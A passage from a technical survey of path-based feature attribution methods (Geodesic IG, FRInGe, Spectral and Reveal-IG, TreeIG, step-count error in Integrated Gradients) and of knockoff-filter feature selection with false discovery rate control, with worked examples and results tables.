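3. Find the cheapest chain of links from the replacement to the input.
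4. Add up the slopes along this chain to get the scores.

The printed formula for step 4 multiplies the slopes on every link by the feature's whole displacement instead of its movement on that link. If the output is simply x₁, a chain of ten links would give x₁ ten times the correct score. The paper uses the correct form elsewhere, and the image experiments probably did too. The example heat map from those experiments gives credit to black jets against a black replacement, but the printed formula would give them a score of zero.

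Images have too many pixels for a useful sample of points, so Salek and Enguehard start from the straight line and adjust its points to balance staying near the line against avoiding steep regions. As printed, the second term of their objective has the wrong sign and would pull the route toward steep regions.

### How Geodesic IG does in tests

The first test uses the two half-moon clouds from earlier, with 10,000 points and a replacement where the network's output for the upper moon is near zero. Salek and Enguehard add up the absolute scores for each point, take the half with the largest totals, and measure what share of those points the network assigns to the upper moon. They repeat this at different noise levels and report the area under the resulting curve, which can be at most 0.60.

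| Method | Half-moons | Photographs, drop in probability | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic IG, linked points | 0.531 | – | – |
| Geodesic IG, adjusted line | 0.504 | 0.27 | 840 |
| Occlusion | 0.520 | 0.19 | 30 |
| IG | 0.487 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.470 | – | – |
| Guided IG | 0.361 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Random scores | 0.299 | 0.16 | – |

Occlusion, which replaces parts of the input and measures the change in output, performs nearly as well as Geodesic IG on the half-moons without using a route. The test is also a poor measure of how well a method divides credit between the two features, because ranking the points by the network's output alone would do almost perfectly without scoring either feature. The test mostly detects large positive and negative scores that cancel each other when added but inflate the total of their absolute values.

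In the photograph test, Salek and Enguehard masked the highest-scoring pixels in 100 images from the Pascal VOC dataset and measured how far the predicted probability fell, averaged over different amounts of masking. Geodesic IG scored 0.27 and IG scored 0.21, which is a large lead for this test, but they give no confidence intervals. Each image took about 14 minutes. They used a black replacement throughout. A route that can bend away from black gives credit to black pixels, so the test does not show how much of the lead would remain with a better replacement.

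### Does Geodesic IG prevent cancellation?

Salek and Enguehard also claim a theorem. It states that the absolute scores add up to the absolute change in output,

Σ |scoreᵢ| = |F(x) − F(x̃)|

if and only if the route is a geodesic. This would mean that scores on a geodesic never cancel.

A linear function shows that the theorem is false. Let the output be x₁ − x₂, the replacement (0, 0) and the input (2, 1). The slopes are 1 and −1 everywhere, so every route gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of −1. The scores' absolute values add to 3, but the output changes by only 1. The theorem's conditions hold because the function is smooth, its slopes are never zero, and the straight line from the replacement to the input is a geodesic, since the output rises steadily along it.

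The proof wrongly assumes that a geodesic runs parallel to the gradient. If it did, each feature would move in proportion to its slope, so slope times movement would be proportional to the slope squared, and all the scores would have the same sign. But a route from (0, 0) parallel to the gradient (1, −1) goes to points such as (1, −1) and (2, −2) and never reaches (2, 1). The definition of length doesn't require a geodesic to follow the gradient, because movement along lines of equal output adds no length.

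The proof of the converse also has a gap. It assumes that a feature with a positive total score never lost credit anywhere on the route.

Removing the cancellation in this example would be wrong, because the change in x₁ raises the output by 2 and the change in x₂ lowers it by 1. Completeness, linearity and dummy together require exactly these scores, so no method can satisfy all three axioms and always avoid cancellation.

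The method may still reduce cancellation when a classifier is flat except at a steep boundary. The algorithms favor routes that cross the boundary by the shortest way, roughly at right angles. There the route does run nearly parallel to the gradient, so the scores from the crossing mostly share a sign. This would explain why the method works well on the half-moons even though the theorem fails.

### Planning the route through the predictions

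Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, plan a route through the network's predictions first and then find images to match:

1. Take the network's class probabilities for the image as the start, and equal probabilities for all classes as the end.
2. Take the square root of every probability, which places both ends on a sphere, and mark evenly spaced points on the shortest arc between them.
3. Change the image so that its prediction moves toward the next mark, with limits on how much the prediction and the pixels may change at once.
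4. Continue to the last mark, and add up the slope of the original class's output times each pixel's movement.

With two classes and a starting prediction of 0.9, the halfway mark is about 0.72 and the final mark is 0.5, so the method moves the image toward the decision boundary. With 1,000 classes, it moves the image toward one for which the network gives every class the same probability. The scores sum to the change in output between the input and the final image on the path, whose prediction may not reach the final mark.

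This avoids choosing a replacement by hand, but the last image may not look neutral to a person. As with the boundary searches, small unnatural changes may be enough to change the network's output. Martino and Tschiatschek penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which rules out some of these changes.

On six image classifiers, FRInGe improved most clearly on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, a test based on the sizes of scores as well as their order. It was competitive with other methods on the usual masking tests.

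### Introducing the input in stages

Spectral IG brings in the main structure of an image before its fine detail. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, take the difference between the input and the replacement and split it into simple patterns by singular value decomposition. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and its singular value σᵢ measures its strength. Pattern i starts to appear at

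sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is fully present at sᵢ + ω, where σ₁ belongs to the strongest pattern and ω controls how much the stages overlap. With their choice of ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern grows over the first 40% of the route, a pattern half as strong grows between 30% and 70%, and the weakest ones grow over the last 40%. Setting ω = 1 gives ordinary IG.

The method needs one decomposition per image and keeps completeness. It can also give credit to a black pixel whose replacement value is also black, because early patterns may brighten the pixel before later ones darken it again. Kim and colleagues report cleaner heat maps and better test results than earlier path methods. They prove that a sequence of the strongest patterns reproduces the image as accurately as possible at each level of complexity, but note that this doesn't make the scores more faithful to the classifier.

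*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) describes Reveal-IG, which replaces the single input at each point on the path with a distribution of possible inputs that gradually narrows. For photographs, the method starts with independent random noise in every pixel, then shifts the average toward the real image while reducing the noise, without removing it entirely. At each stage, it estimates the network's average output over the distribution. A pixel's score is the sum of the effects of the shift in its average and the reduction in its noise.

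For tabular data, one version of the method draws each feature from values in the training set and gradually gives more weight to values close to the observed one. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

Murphy and Shrestha are motivated by a problem they call shadows. They place a bump in a function of two features and move it in a circle around the replacement, keeping the input fixed and far from the bump. When the bump crosses the straight line between the replacement and the input, the IG scores change sharply, even though the function near the input hasn't changed. Averaging over a broad cloud weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

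On 1,000 photographs, Reveal-IG's largest gains came in tests that use the signs of the scores. One test ranks pixels by positive score, restores or removes them in that order, and subtracts the removal result from the restoration result. For the ResNet-50 network, Reveal-IG scored 0.234, compared with 0.104 for Guided IG and 0.076 for IG. When the ranking ignored signs, Reveal-IG (0.196) scored about the same as Blur-IG (0.199), which sharpens a blurred image step by step. A third test correlates the summed scores of random groups of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are removed. Reveal-IG had the highest correlation, but it was only 0.08.

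On three tables of data, Reveal-IG's scores were generally more stable under small changes to the input. But KernelSHAP, an approximation to the Shapley value, better predicted which features raise or lower the output. Reveal-IG took about seven times as long as IG on photographs and up to 1,000 times as long on tables.

The clouds, like shuffled columns, do not preserve correlations among pixels or features. Because the last cloud still has some spread, the scores sum to a change in average output rather than the exact change in the prediction.

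### Keeping the route near real data

Several methods are designed to keep every input on the route realistic. Enhanced IG, from Jha and colleagues, links neighbouring data points and takes the shortest chain between the replacement and the input. It works like Geodesic IG's first algorithm but does not use the classifier's slopes.

Manifold IG, from Zaher and colleagues, trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them. The method then finds a shortest route along the curved surface of images that the autoencoder can produce. The images along this route look natural, and Zaher's team found that the heat maps were harder to manipulate with adversarial changes. However, the method requires retraining the classifier on reconstructed images, so it explains a classifier slightly different from the original.

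Scores can be misleading even when every input on the route is realistic. Take the earlier classifier 20(x₁ − x₂) + 2x₃, where x₂ is always a copy of x₁. Between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), a route that keeps x₁ and x₂ equal still gives them scores of 20 and −20, while x₃, the only feature that affects predictions on real data, gets 2. The route stays on the data manifold, but the slope for x₁ measures how the output would change if x₁ moved without x₂, and that move would leave the manifold.

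Other methods use a diffusion model to generate the images along the route. Kavak and Wachinger find problems in two of them. One of the two, Denoising Diffusion Path, averages the slopes without multiplying them by the pixels' movements, so it loses completeness. Its route also may not end at the input.

Diffusion IG (2026) trains a diffusion model on random routes in which each feature moves on its own schedule. The method then steers toward routes that should do well on the same masking test used to evaluate it. Without this steering, it keeps 96% to 99% of its best result. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that averaging over many routes accounts for the method's success.

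A related method uses optimal transport, which matches random noise images to real images to minimize the total squared distance between partners. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) trains a flow model, another kind of image generator, to approximate this matching and integrates along the routes it produces. In the ideal case each pair's route is a straight line, as the paper acknowledges, so the method reduces to IG with the matched noise image as the replacement.

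These methods usually change the replacement and the route together, so a better result could come from either change. Kavak and Wachinger separate the two. They first record the bent route a generator takes from a noise image to a photograph and compare it with a straight line between the same endpoints. Next they start straight lines from fresh random noise, which requires no generator. Finally, they compare 16 straight lines from different noise images with 16 random routes from one noise image, using the same amount of computation for each set.

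Each comparison covers 48 combinations of a test, a dataset and a classifier. The table gives the number of combinations in which one method was significantly better than the other.

| Comparison | First better | No clear difference | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line or flow model's route, same endpoints | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straight line or diffusion model's route, same endpoints | 33 | 12 | 3 |
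| Fresh noise and straight line, or flow model's route | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| Fresh noise and straight line, or diffusion model's route | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| 16 noise images with straight lines, or 16 routes from one noise image | 40 | 7 | 1 |

Straightening the diffusion model's strongly curved route usually helped. Straightening the flow model's routes, which are already closer to straight, made less difference. Matching each photograph with its own noise image didn't help much. Swapping noise images between photographs improved the results in 33 of 96 comparisons and worsened them in 7.

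These results do not cover Manifold IG or other methods based on autoencoders. The tests may also favour noise replacements, because they fill masked pixels with the dataset's average colour, which is closer to the average of the noise than to black. This doesn't affect comparisons between routes with the same endpoints, which give no general reason to use a generator. When the amount of computation was equal, using more replacements worked better than using more routes.

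## Computing the sum and checking it

For most classifiers, the integrals that define path-based scores cannot be solved exactly, so software estimates them from a limited number of points on the path. With too few points, the estimate can miss a decision boundary.

### Adding up slopes

With α = 0 at the replacement and α = 1 at the input, the calculation for IG goes as follows:

1. Choose the output to explain. This is usually the probability of one class or its logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability.
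2. Place m points on the line from the replacement to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues put them at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1.
3. Compute the slope of the output for every feature at each point. In a neural network, one backward pass gives all the slopes at once.
4. Average each feature's m slopes and multiply by the distance the feature travels.
5. Add up all the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x̃). Completeness requires the two to be equal. The difference is the completeness gap, usually given as a percentage of F(x) − F(x̃).

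The choice in step 1 affects how much boundary crossings count. With two classes, a logit z gives the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and

slope of p = p(1 − p) × slope of z

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, but only about 0.01 where p = 0.99. Scores for the probability therefore mostly reflect changes near the boundary, while scores for the logit give equal weight to a change in the logit wherever it happens.

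The choice between logit and probability also affects how many points the sum needs. Suppose the logit rises steadily from −50 to 50 along the path. Its slope is constant, so a single point gives the exact total of 100. The probability rises by a total of 1, following an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that crosses 0.5 halfway along the path and climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 within 4.4% of it.

| Steps | Estimated change in probability | Completeness gap |
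|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002 | 99.8% too low |
| 20 | 1.317 | 31.7% too high |
| 100 | 1.000 | under 0.001% |

With 5 steps, the nearest points are at α = 0.4 and 0.6, where the curve is flat. With 20 steps, one point lands exactly on the boundary, and the sum uses the slope at that point for a twentieth of the path. Moving all 20 points by half a step would change the estimate to 0.71. With 100 steps, five points fall in the steep stretch and contribute 85% of the total.

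Martino and Tschiatschek use the trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each step. This helps when slopes change gradually. If the output is x² and x goes from 0 to 1, the 2017 formula with five steps gives 1.2, while the trapezoidal rule gives exactly 1. The trapezoidal rule makes no difference for the sigmoid, because the slopes at both ends of the path are practically zero.

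### How many steps are enough

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, and advised adding steps if the gap is larger. For a translation network, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) measured the gap on about 40,000 photographs that the Inception-v3 network classified correctly. They compared equally spaced points with points placed where they expected the largest errors.

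| Method and placement | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, equal | 71% | 37% | 17% | 6.6% |
| IG, optimised | 40% | 22% | 12% | 6.5% |
| Blur-IG, equal | 89% | 55% | 27% | 11% |
| Blur-IG, optimised | 27% | 12% | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Guided IG, equal | 79% | 79% | 73% | 61% |
| Guided IG, optimised | 67% | 73% | 71% | 61% |

The low end of the 2017 range is far too small for this network, and even 128 steps miss the 5% target on average.

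Their placement rule comes from an approximate limit on the error. If g(α) is a feature's slope times its speed along the path, the error is at most about

½ Σ |g′(αᵢ)| (αᵢ₊₁ − αᵢ)²

Steps should therefore be short where the slopes change quickly. When there are many steps, the limit is smallest if steps are half as long where the slopes change four times as fast. Swain and Singhi estimated the rates of change from 200 photographs and used the same step positions for every image. For IG, the slopes changed fastest near α = 0.1, where the image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise.

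With Blur-IG, 16 optimised steps did as well as 64 equal ones. The advantage was smaller for IG and had vanished by 128 steps. The rule also relies on the slopes changing at about the same α for every input. This held for the photographs that Swain and Singhi inspected, but in a table of patients, the boundaries may fall at very different α for different patients. Guided IG's gap barely shrinks with more steps because adding steps changes its path as well as the sampling.

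Another option is to place the points at random. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) does this while moving features in randomly ordered groups. Random placement has no systematic error, but completeness holds only on average over many runs. In the sigmoid example, the total has a standard error of 0.89 with 20 random points and 0.40 with 100. Random points make more sense when a method already averages over many paths, as expected gradients does.

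### Steps where the output is flat

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, the logit of the labelled class reached 90% of its total rise at α = 0.28 on average for Inception-v3, 0.38 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for VGG-19. The flattening after that point is called saturation. With 100 equal steps on Inception-v3, about 72 would fall in the flat part, and the other 28 would account for most of the total.

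But the flat part still dominates the heat map. Its scores were about 2.5 times as large in magnitude as the steep part's for Inception-v3 and 1.8 times as large for the other two networks.

Placing the points better makes the sum more accurate, but even an exact sum would include these contributions. Yang and colleagues, who developed IDGI, also distinguish numerical error from the noise each step adds when it moves partly in directions that don't change the output. Dropping the flat part improved masking test results for all three networks, for example from 0.249 to 0.284 for Inception-v3, but it also removes about a tenth of the total.

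A plot of the output against α shows how much of the path is flat, and it requires almost no extra computation because IG already runs the network at those points.

### Exact sums for decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a person's waist is above 95 cm, and returns a fixed value for each set of results. Its output is flat except for jumps at the thresholds, where the slope does not exist. Software can estimate a slope by comparing the outputs at two nearby points, but the estimate is zero if no threshold lies between them and very large if one does.

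*TreeIG* (Hentschel, 2026) shows that this works badly for a tree with one feature, five thresholds and a true change of 1. The sum was 0 with 5 steps, 1.155 with both 20 and 100 steps, and 1.008 with 1,000. For a model that adds up many trees to predict house prices, the median gap with 1,000 steps was still 86%.

TreeIG avoids slopes by finding every jump. If feature j has a threshold at c, the path reaches it at

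α = (c − x̃ⱼ)/(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ)

The method discards thresholds in branches that the path does not enter. For each remaining threshold, it computes the output just before and just after the path crosses it, and attributes the whole jump in output to that threshold's feature. The jumps add up to exactly F(x) − F(x̃), and there is no step count to choose. On the house price data, this was thousands of times faster than using 1,000 steps.

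Suppose a tree gives a diabetes score of 0.1 to anyone with a waist of 95 cm or less. For larger waists, it gives 0.3 if BMI is 28 or less and 0.8 otherwise. The path runs from a waist of 85 and a BMI of 24 to a waist of 105 and a BMI of 30. It crosses the waist threshold at α = 0.5, where the output rises by 0.2, and the BMI threshold at α = 0.67, where it rises by 0.5.

If the person's BMI is 34 instead, the path passes a BMI of 28 at α = 0.4. The waist is still below 95 cm at that point, so the output doesn't change. The output jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 when the waist crosses 95 cm, and waist gets all 0.7. Raising the BMI has therefore reduced BMI's score from 0.5 to zero, although the arithmetic is exact in both cases.

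Hentschel also gives a version that does not need to read the tree. It runs the model at M points, finds the intervals in which the output changes, and moves one feature at a time across each interval to see which one reproduces the jump. With Q jumps and p features, this takes about M + Qp runs of the model. The total is correct for any M, so a grid that is too coarse still passes the completeness check. If two crossings fall in the same interval, the method may divide the credit wrongly, and splitting the interval further fixes this.

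For classifiers that sum the scores of many trees, TreeIG explains the logit. Hentschel leaves out forests that average class probabilities, but the same arithmetic should work for them because the average also changes only in jumps.

### Estimating accuracy curves

The swap and permutation integrals need only predictions, so they work for trees and networks alike:

1. Train the classifier on part of the data and keep the rest for measuring accuracy.
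2. Choose a grid of path positions, such as every 0.5 from λ = 0 to λ = 10.
3. Move one column to each position in turn, run the classifier on the held-out cases and record the accuracy.
4. Subtract each accuracy from the starting accuracy and compute the area under the resulting curve with the trapezoidal rule.
5. Repeat for every other column, including the knockoffs, and subtract each knockoff's area from its original's.

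Gimenez and colleagues do not specify a grid or a separate set of cases. Held-out cases are safer because an overfitted classifier has memorised its training cases, so moving almost any column can make it misclassify them. This affects an irrelevant column and its knockoff alike, so it should not bias their comparison, but it adds noise.

The grid can be coarser than the one needed for summing slopes. A sum of slopes needs grid points near each place where the path crosses a boundary, whereas a lost prediction stays lost until another crossing restores it. A coarse grid can still mismeasure or miss a short loss. For made-up feature C, whose true area is 0.28, a grid spacing of 0.5 gives 0.20, and a spacing of 1 misses the loss between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.9. Since realistic inputs lie mostly at small λ, a finer grid makes sense there.

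With d features, there are 2d columns to move. The UK Biobank data that Gimenez and colleagues used have 284 features and 17,596 people. Testing twenty positions beyond λ = 0 would take 568 × 20 = 11,360 passes through the data, or about 200 million predictions if everyone were included. IG with 100 steps would need about 1.8 million slope calculations for the same people, because each calculation covers all the columns at once.

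Repeating the random draws takes more computation. A new shuffle requires only new predictions, but a new set of knockoffs requires retraining the classifier, which takes the knockoff columns as inputs. Gimenez and colleagues prove that scores may contain randomness of their own, as long as swapping a feature with its knockoff swaps the distributions of their scores. Averaging over several shuffles meets this condition. Averaging over several sets of knockoffs can break the symmetry that the selection rule relies on, so those repeats are better for checking how stable the scores are.

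### The standard error of an area

The area is an average of one contribution per case, so with n held-out cases and a standard deviation s among the contributions,

standard error = s/√n

Feature A lowers accuracy by 30 points at λ = 0.5. If 30% of cases become wrong there and stay wrong, each of those cases contributes 9.5 and the rest contribute zero. The standard deviation across cases is then 9.5 × √(0.3 × 0.7) = 4.35. With 1,000 cases, the area is 2.85 with a standard error of 0.14, and halving that error would take 4,000 cases.

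The accuracies at the 20 positions are all measured on the same cases, so an unusual sample shifts the whole curve. A finer grid does not reduce this noise. Treating the accuracies as independent measurements would give a standard error of only about 0.03, which is too low.

The final score also includes noise from the knockoff. Suppose that moving an irrelevant column makes predictions wrong for 10% of cases from λ = 2 onward, and that moving its knockoff does the same for a separate random 10%. The expected difference is zero, but with 1,000 cases its standard error is 0.11. One should subtract the two contributions case by case before computing s, because the same cases may go wrong when either column is moved.

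This formula accounts only for variation from the choice of held-out cases. Retraining the classifier or drawing new knockoffs can change the scores more, and the only way to measure that change is to repeat those steps.

### Finding faults

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Large completeness gap | Too few steps, or slopes of the logit compared with a change in probability | Double m, and use the same output throughout |
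| Gap stays large as m grows | Output moves in jumps, or the route depends on m | Sum the jumps, or fix the route first |
| Small gap, but scores change with m | Errors that cancel in the total | Keep doubling m until the scores settle |
| Accuracy falls equally for every column | Inputs off the data manifold, or accuracy measured on training cases | Use more realistic replacements, a shorter path or held-out cases |
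| Accuracy barely falls for any column | Replacements close to the originals, or a classifier that has learned little | Lengthen the path or improve the classifier |

The percentage gap is useless when F(x) and F(x̃) are nearly equal, as with the patient whose actual and replacement temperatures were both abnormal. An absolute limit on the gap works better in such cases.

The scores can contain large errors even when the gap is small. Suppose the output is the sum of two sigmoids as steep as the earlier one. The first depends on feature 1 and crosses its midpoint at α = 0.5, and the second depends on feature 2 and crosses at α = 0.525. Both features should score 1. With 20 steps they score 1.32 and 0.71, yet the total is 2.02 instead of 2, a gap of 1.2%. Swain and Singhi note more generally that the gap is only a lower limit on the true error, because errors of opposite sign cancel. Doubling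 m and comparing the individual scores is therefore a stricter test than comparing totals.

If the scores have settled and the gap is small, the arithmetic is probably right. That doesn't show whether the path was a good choice, because completeness holds for any smooth path between any two inputs. For example, paths from a black image and a white image can both pass the check but produce scores that highlight different dogs in the same picture.

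Martino and Tschiatschek measured the two kinds of error separately in FRInGe, which is designed to move an image through a planned series of predictions. Limiting how far the image could move in one step cut the average gap for VGG-19 from 26% to 1.4%, but it also put the predictions along the route nearly five times as far from the planned ones.

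## Selecting features with knockoffs and a controlled error rate

Swap integrals rank the features but don't show how many to select. The knockoff filter, which Barber and Candès (2015) introduced in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*, sets the cut-off. It keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below a target q that the user chooses in advance. The FDR is the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant given all the other features.

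### The procedure from start to finish

Gimenez and colleagues combine the filter with the swap integral as follows:

1. Model how the features vary together, without using the label. They fit a Gaussian mixture, which treats the cases as coming from several hidden groups, each with its own Gaussian distribution.
2. Draw a knockoff of every feature from that model.
3. Train one classifier on the d original columns and the d knockoff columns together.
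4. Compute the swap integral Sⱼ of each original column and S̃ⱼ of each knockoff column.
5. Subtract to get Wⱼ = Sⱼ − S̃ⱼ.
6. Find the threshold T for the target q.
7. Select every feature with Wⱼ ≥ T.

In step 2, they pick a group for each case at random, according to how probable it is that the case belongs to each one. If the group has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the knockoffs of a case x come from a Gaussian distribution with

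mean = x − DΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

covariance = 2D − DΣ⁻¹D

The diagonal matrix D controls how far the knockoffs can lie from the originals. These formulas give the recipe used earlier for waist and BMI when there is a single group, the mean is zero and the diagonal entries of D are 0.2. Gimenez and colleagues prove that the knockoffs are valid if the mixture is the true distribution of the features. They also extend the method to other models with hidden variables, such as the hidden Markov models used for genetic data.

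### Setting the threshold

The threshold T is the smallest positive t for which

(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

Only the magnitudes of the W values need checking as candidates for t. If none meets the limit, the filter selects no features.

Suppose ten features have W values of 3.1, 2.6, 2.2, 1.7, 1.4, −0.9, 0.8, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2.

| t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Ratio |
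|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 0.38 |

With q = 0.3, the threshold is 0.6 and the filter selects seven features. The rule takes the smallest t that meets the limit, even if the ratio is above the limit at larger values of t, as it is here at t = 0.8 and t = 0.9. With q = 0.2, the threshold is 1.4 and the filter selects five features. With q = 0.1, it selects none.

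The numerator is never below 1, so with a target of q the filter selects either at least 1/q features or none. The minimum is four features for a target of 0.3, five for 0.2 and twenty for 0.05. Gimenez and colleagues chose a target of 0.3 for their real data because of this minimum.

### Why the error rate holds for any score

The guarantee depends on the sign-flip property, which means that exchanging a feature's column with its knockoff's column before training changes the sign of Wⱼ and leaves every other W the same. The swap integral has this property as long as training treats all columns alike, because the classifier then gets the same information in different positions, and Sⱼ and S̃ⱼ swap values.

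Suppose feature j is irrelevant. By the definition of a knockoff, swapping the feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of the 2d columns unchanged. The swap also preserves their relationship with the label, because the label depends only on the other original features, which stay in place. The swapped dataset is therefore as probable as the actual one, and Wⱼ is as likely to be −1.4 as 1.4. Applying the same argument to the other irrelevant features in turn shows that the signs of their W values behave like independent coin flips.

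About as many irrelevant features have W ≥ t as have W ≤ −t, so the number of features with W ≤ −t roughly estimates how many irrelevant features lie above the threshold t. Dividing this count by the number of selected features estimates the share of false selections. The estimate is usually a little too high because the count may also include some relevant features.

The added 1 matters when the filter selects few features. Barber and Candès also give a version without it, which controls a slightly different quantity, the expected value of

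false selections / (all selections + 1/q)

Suppose all ten features are irrelevant and q = 0.3. Without the 1, the filter selects something whenever the W with the largest absolute value is positive, which happens half the time. Including the other cases where it selects something, it selects at least one feature in 54% of datasets. Every selection is false, so the FDR is 0.54. With the 1, the FDR is 0.08.

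Barber and Candès proved their results for linear regression. Candès, Fan, Janson and Lv extended the guarantee in 2018 to any relationship between the features and the label, provided that the knockoffs are valid. Gimenez and Zou (2019), in *Discovering Conditionally Salient Features with Statistical Guarantees*, point out that the error rate then depends on the model of the features, while power, the share of relevant features that the filter finds, depends on how well the classifier and the score capture the features' relationship with the label. A classifier with low accuracy therefore still keeps the FDR below q, and so would a score made of random numbers, though it would rarely find anything.

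The sign-flip property is easy to break by accident. If the originals come before their knockoffs and the training program settles ties in favour of earlier columns, the originals' W values shift upward. Randomising the column order before training prevents this. The upper limit Λ can be chosen safely using only the absolute sizes of the W values, but trying several limits and keeping the one that selects the most features breaks the property, because that choice depends on the signs of the W values.

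### When the feature model is too simple

Gimenez and colleagues first tested what happens when the model in step 1 is wrong. They generated 30 features from a mixture of three correlated Gaussians. The first ten determined a yes-or-no label, the next ten were irrelevant but correlated with the first ten, and the last ten were irrelevant and independent of the rest. They used the absolute coefficients of a logistic regression as importance scores, not swap integrals. They repeated the procedure 40 times with new data and a target error rate of 0.2.

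Knockoffs from a fitted mixture of three Gaussians gave an average share of false selections of 0.18. Knockoffs from a single Gaussian gave 0.56.

A single Gaussian fails because correlations within the groups can cancel in the data as a whole. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 in one group and −0.9 in another group of the same size, with equal means and variances, their overall correlation is zero. A single Gaussian then models them as independent and produces knockoffs that are unrelated to the other features. In the experiment, the ten irrelevant features that were correlated with relevant ones had high coefficients, but their knockoffs had coefficients near zero. These features therefore had large, positive W values, so the filter selected them.

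The fitted model doesn't have to be exactly right. Gimenez and colleagues also generated features from mixtures of t-distributions, which produce more extreme values than Gaussians do, and drew knockoffs from fitted Gaussian mixtures. With enough groups in the fitted model, the FDR stayed at the target of 0.2.

### How much power the swap integral adds

Gimenez and colleagues compared five scores on features generated from mixtures of 5, 10 and 20 Gaussians. For each class, they drew a random third-degree polynomial of the relevant features. The label was the class whose polynomial had the highest value after they added a little noise. The swap integral had the highest power throughout. Its power stayed high as the number of Gaussians grew, while the power of the other scores fell. The FDR stayed at the target level for all five scores, so the swap integral didn't gain power by accepting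 more false selections.

The choice of score can greatly affect power. In a related test with polynomial labels, using coefficients from the Lasso, a linear model that sets weak coefficients to zero, as scores gave almost no power because a linear model can't fit such labels.

The next experiments used real features from three datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Groups in the fitted mixture |
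|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 17,596 | 284 | 9 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 10 | 15 |
| Polish company bankruptcy | 10,503 | 64 | 25 |

Gimenez and colleagues randomly chose which features were relevant and used a polynomial in those features to generate labels, repeating this 100 times for each dataset. The swap integral had at least as much power as the other scores at every target FDR, and sometimes much more.

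They didn't measure the FDR on these datasets. They explain that the guarantee is an average over new draws of the features, and a real dataset is only one draw. But they had generated the labels, so they knew which selections were false, and the share of false selections would still have been a useful warning. Without it, the power comparison is harder to interpret, because if the fitted mixtures were poor, some scores could have found more relevant features simply by selecting more features, both relevant and irrelevant.

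### What it selected with real labels

Finally, they ran the procedure on the real labels with a target of 0.3, using a network with four hidden layers of 100 units. For breast cancer in the UK Biobank, it selected 14 of the 284 features, including the number of cigarettes a person used to smoke daily, weekly intake of spirits and of white wine, exposure to particulate air pollution, the father's age at death, ankle width and a timing from a cognitive test. At this target, around four of the 14 could be false on average, and the procedure does not identify which ones.

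The main text of the 2019 paper lists eight of the ten features as selected for predicting the success of a bank's telephone marketing, but the appendix lists all ten. If the appendix is right, all ten W values were positive. In that case, either every feature matters, which is possible with so few, or the knockoffs made the W values too high.

For bankruptcy, the appendix lists four selected features, all ratios involving profits or retained earnings. Four is the smallest nonzero number that a target of 0.3 allows. If one of those features had scored slightly lower than its knockoff, the filter might have selected nothing.

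### Does staying among real data explain the gain?

Gimenez and colleagues attribute the swap integral's higher power to its path, which stays among real data for longer. The mixture experiments support this argument's claim about direction. A shuffled value comes from the case's own group one time in five when there are five equally common groups, and one time in twenty when there are twenty. As the number of groups rose, shuffling therefore created more combinations that belong to no group, and permutation lost power.

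When the groups are well separated, a knockoff nearly always comes from the case's own group. Because a Gaussian density has a single peak along any line, no point between the original value and such a knockoff is less typical of the group than both of them. In these experiments, the swap path should therefore rarely leave the region where the data lie before λ = 1.

But values from other groups also tend to be farther away, so here too the effects of direction and distance are mixed. Other scores also lost power, so the classification problem itself may have become harder with more groups, and the experiments don't show how much of permutation's decline came from this.

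The comparison with a single swap fits the explanation less well. On data from a mixture of ten Gaussians, the integral had much more power than the single swap. For the reasons given earlier, most of that gain probably came from the part of the path beyond the knockoff, where the inputs stop looking like real data. Computing the integral with an upper limit of 1 or 2 would test this.

### Later scores for the knockoff filter

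Since 2019, several groups have proposed other scores for neural networks and other nonlinear models. Mason and Fei (2025), in *Novel Knockoff Generation and Importance Measures with Heterogeneous Data*, use the average size of the slope at the input, which they call the mean absolute local derivative (MALD):

score of feature j = average over cases of |slope of the prediction for feature j|ʳ

The user chooses the power r. A random forest has no useful slopes, so Mason and Fei move the feature a short distance b and divide the change in prediction by b. They set b = n^(−1/5), where n is the number of cases, which gives b = 0.25 for their simulations with 1,024 cases. The forest version can therefore detect only boundaries within 0.25 of a case, while the swap integral follows the feature for up to ten displacements. For a feature with categories, such as tissue type, they use the difference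 between the highest and lowest predictions across the categories, which avoids a path through values like "half liver".

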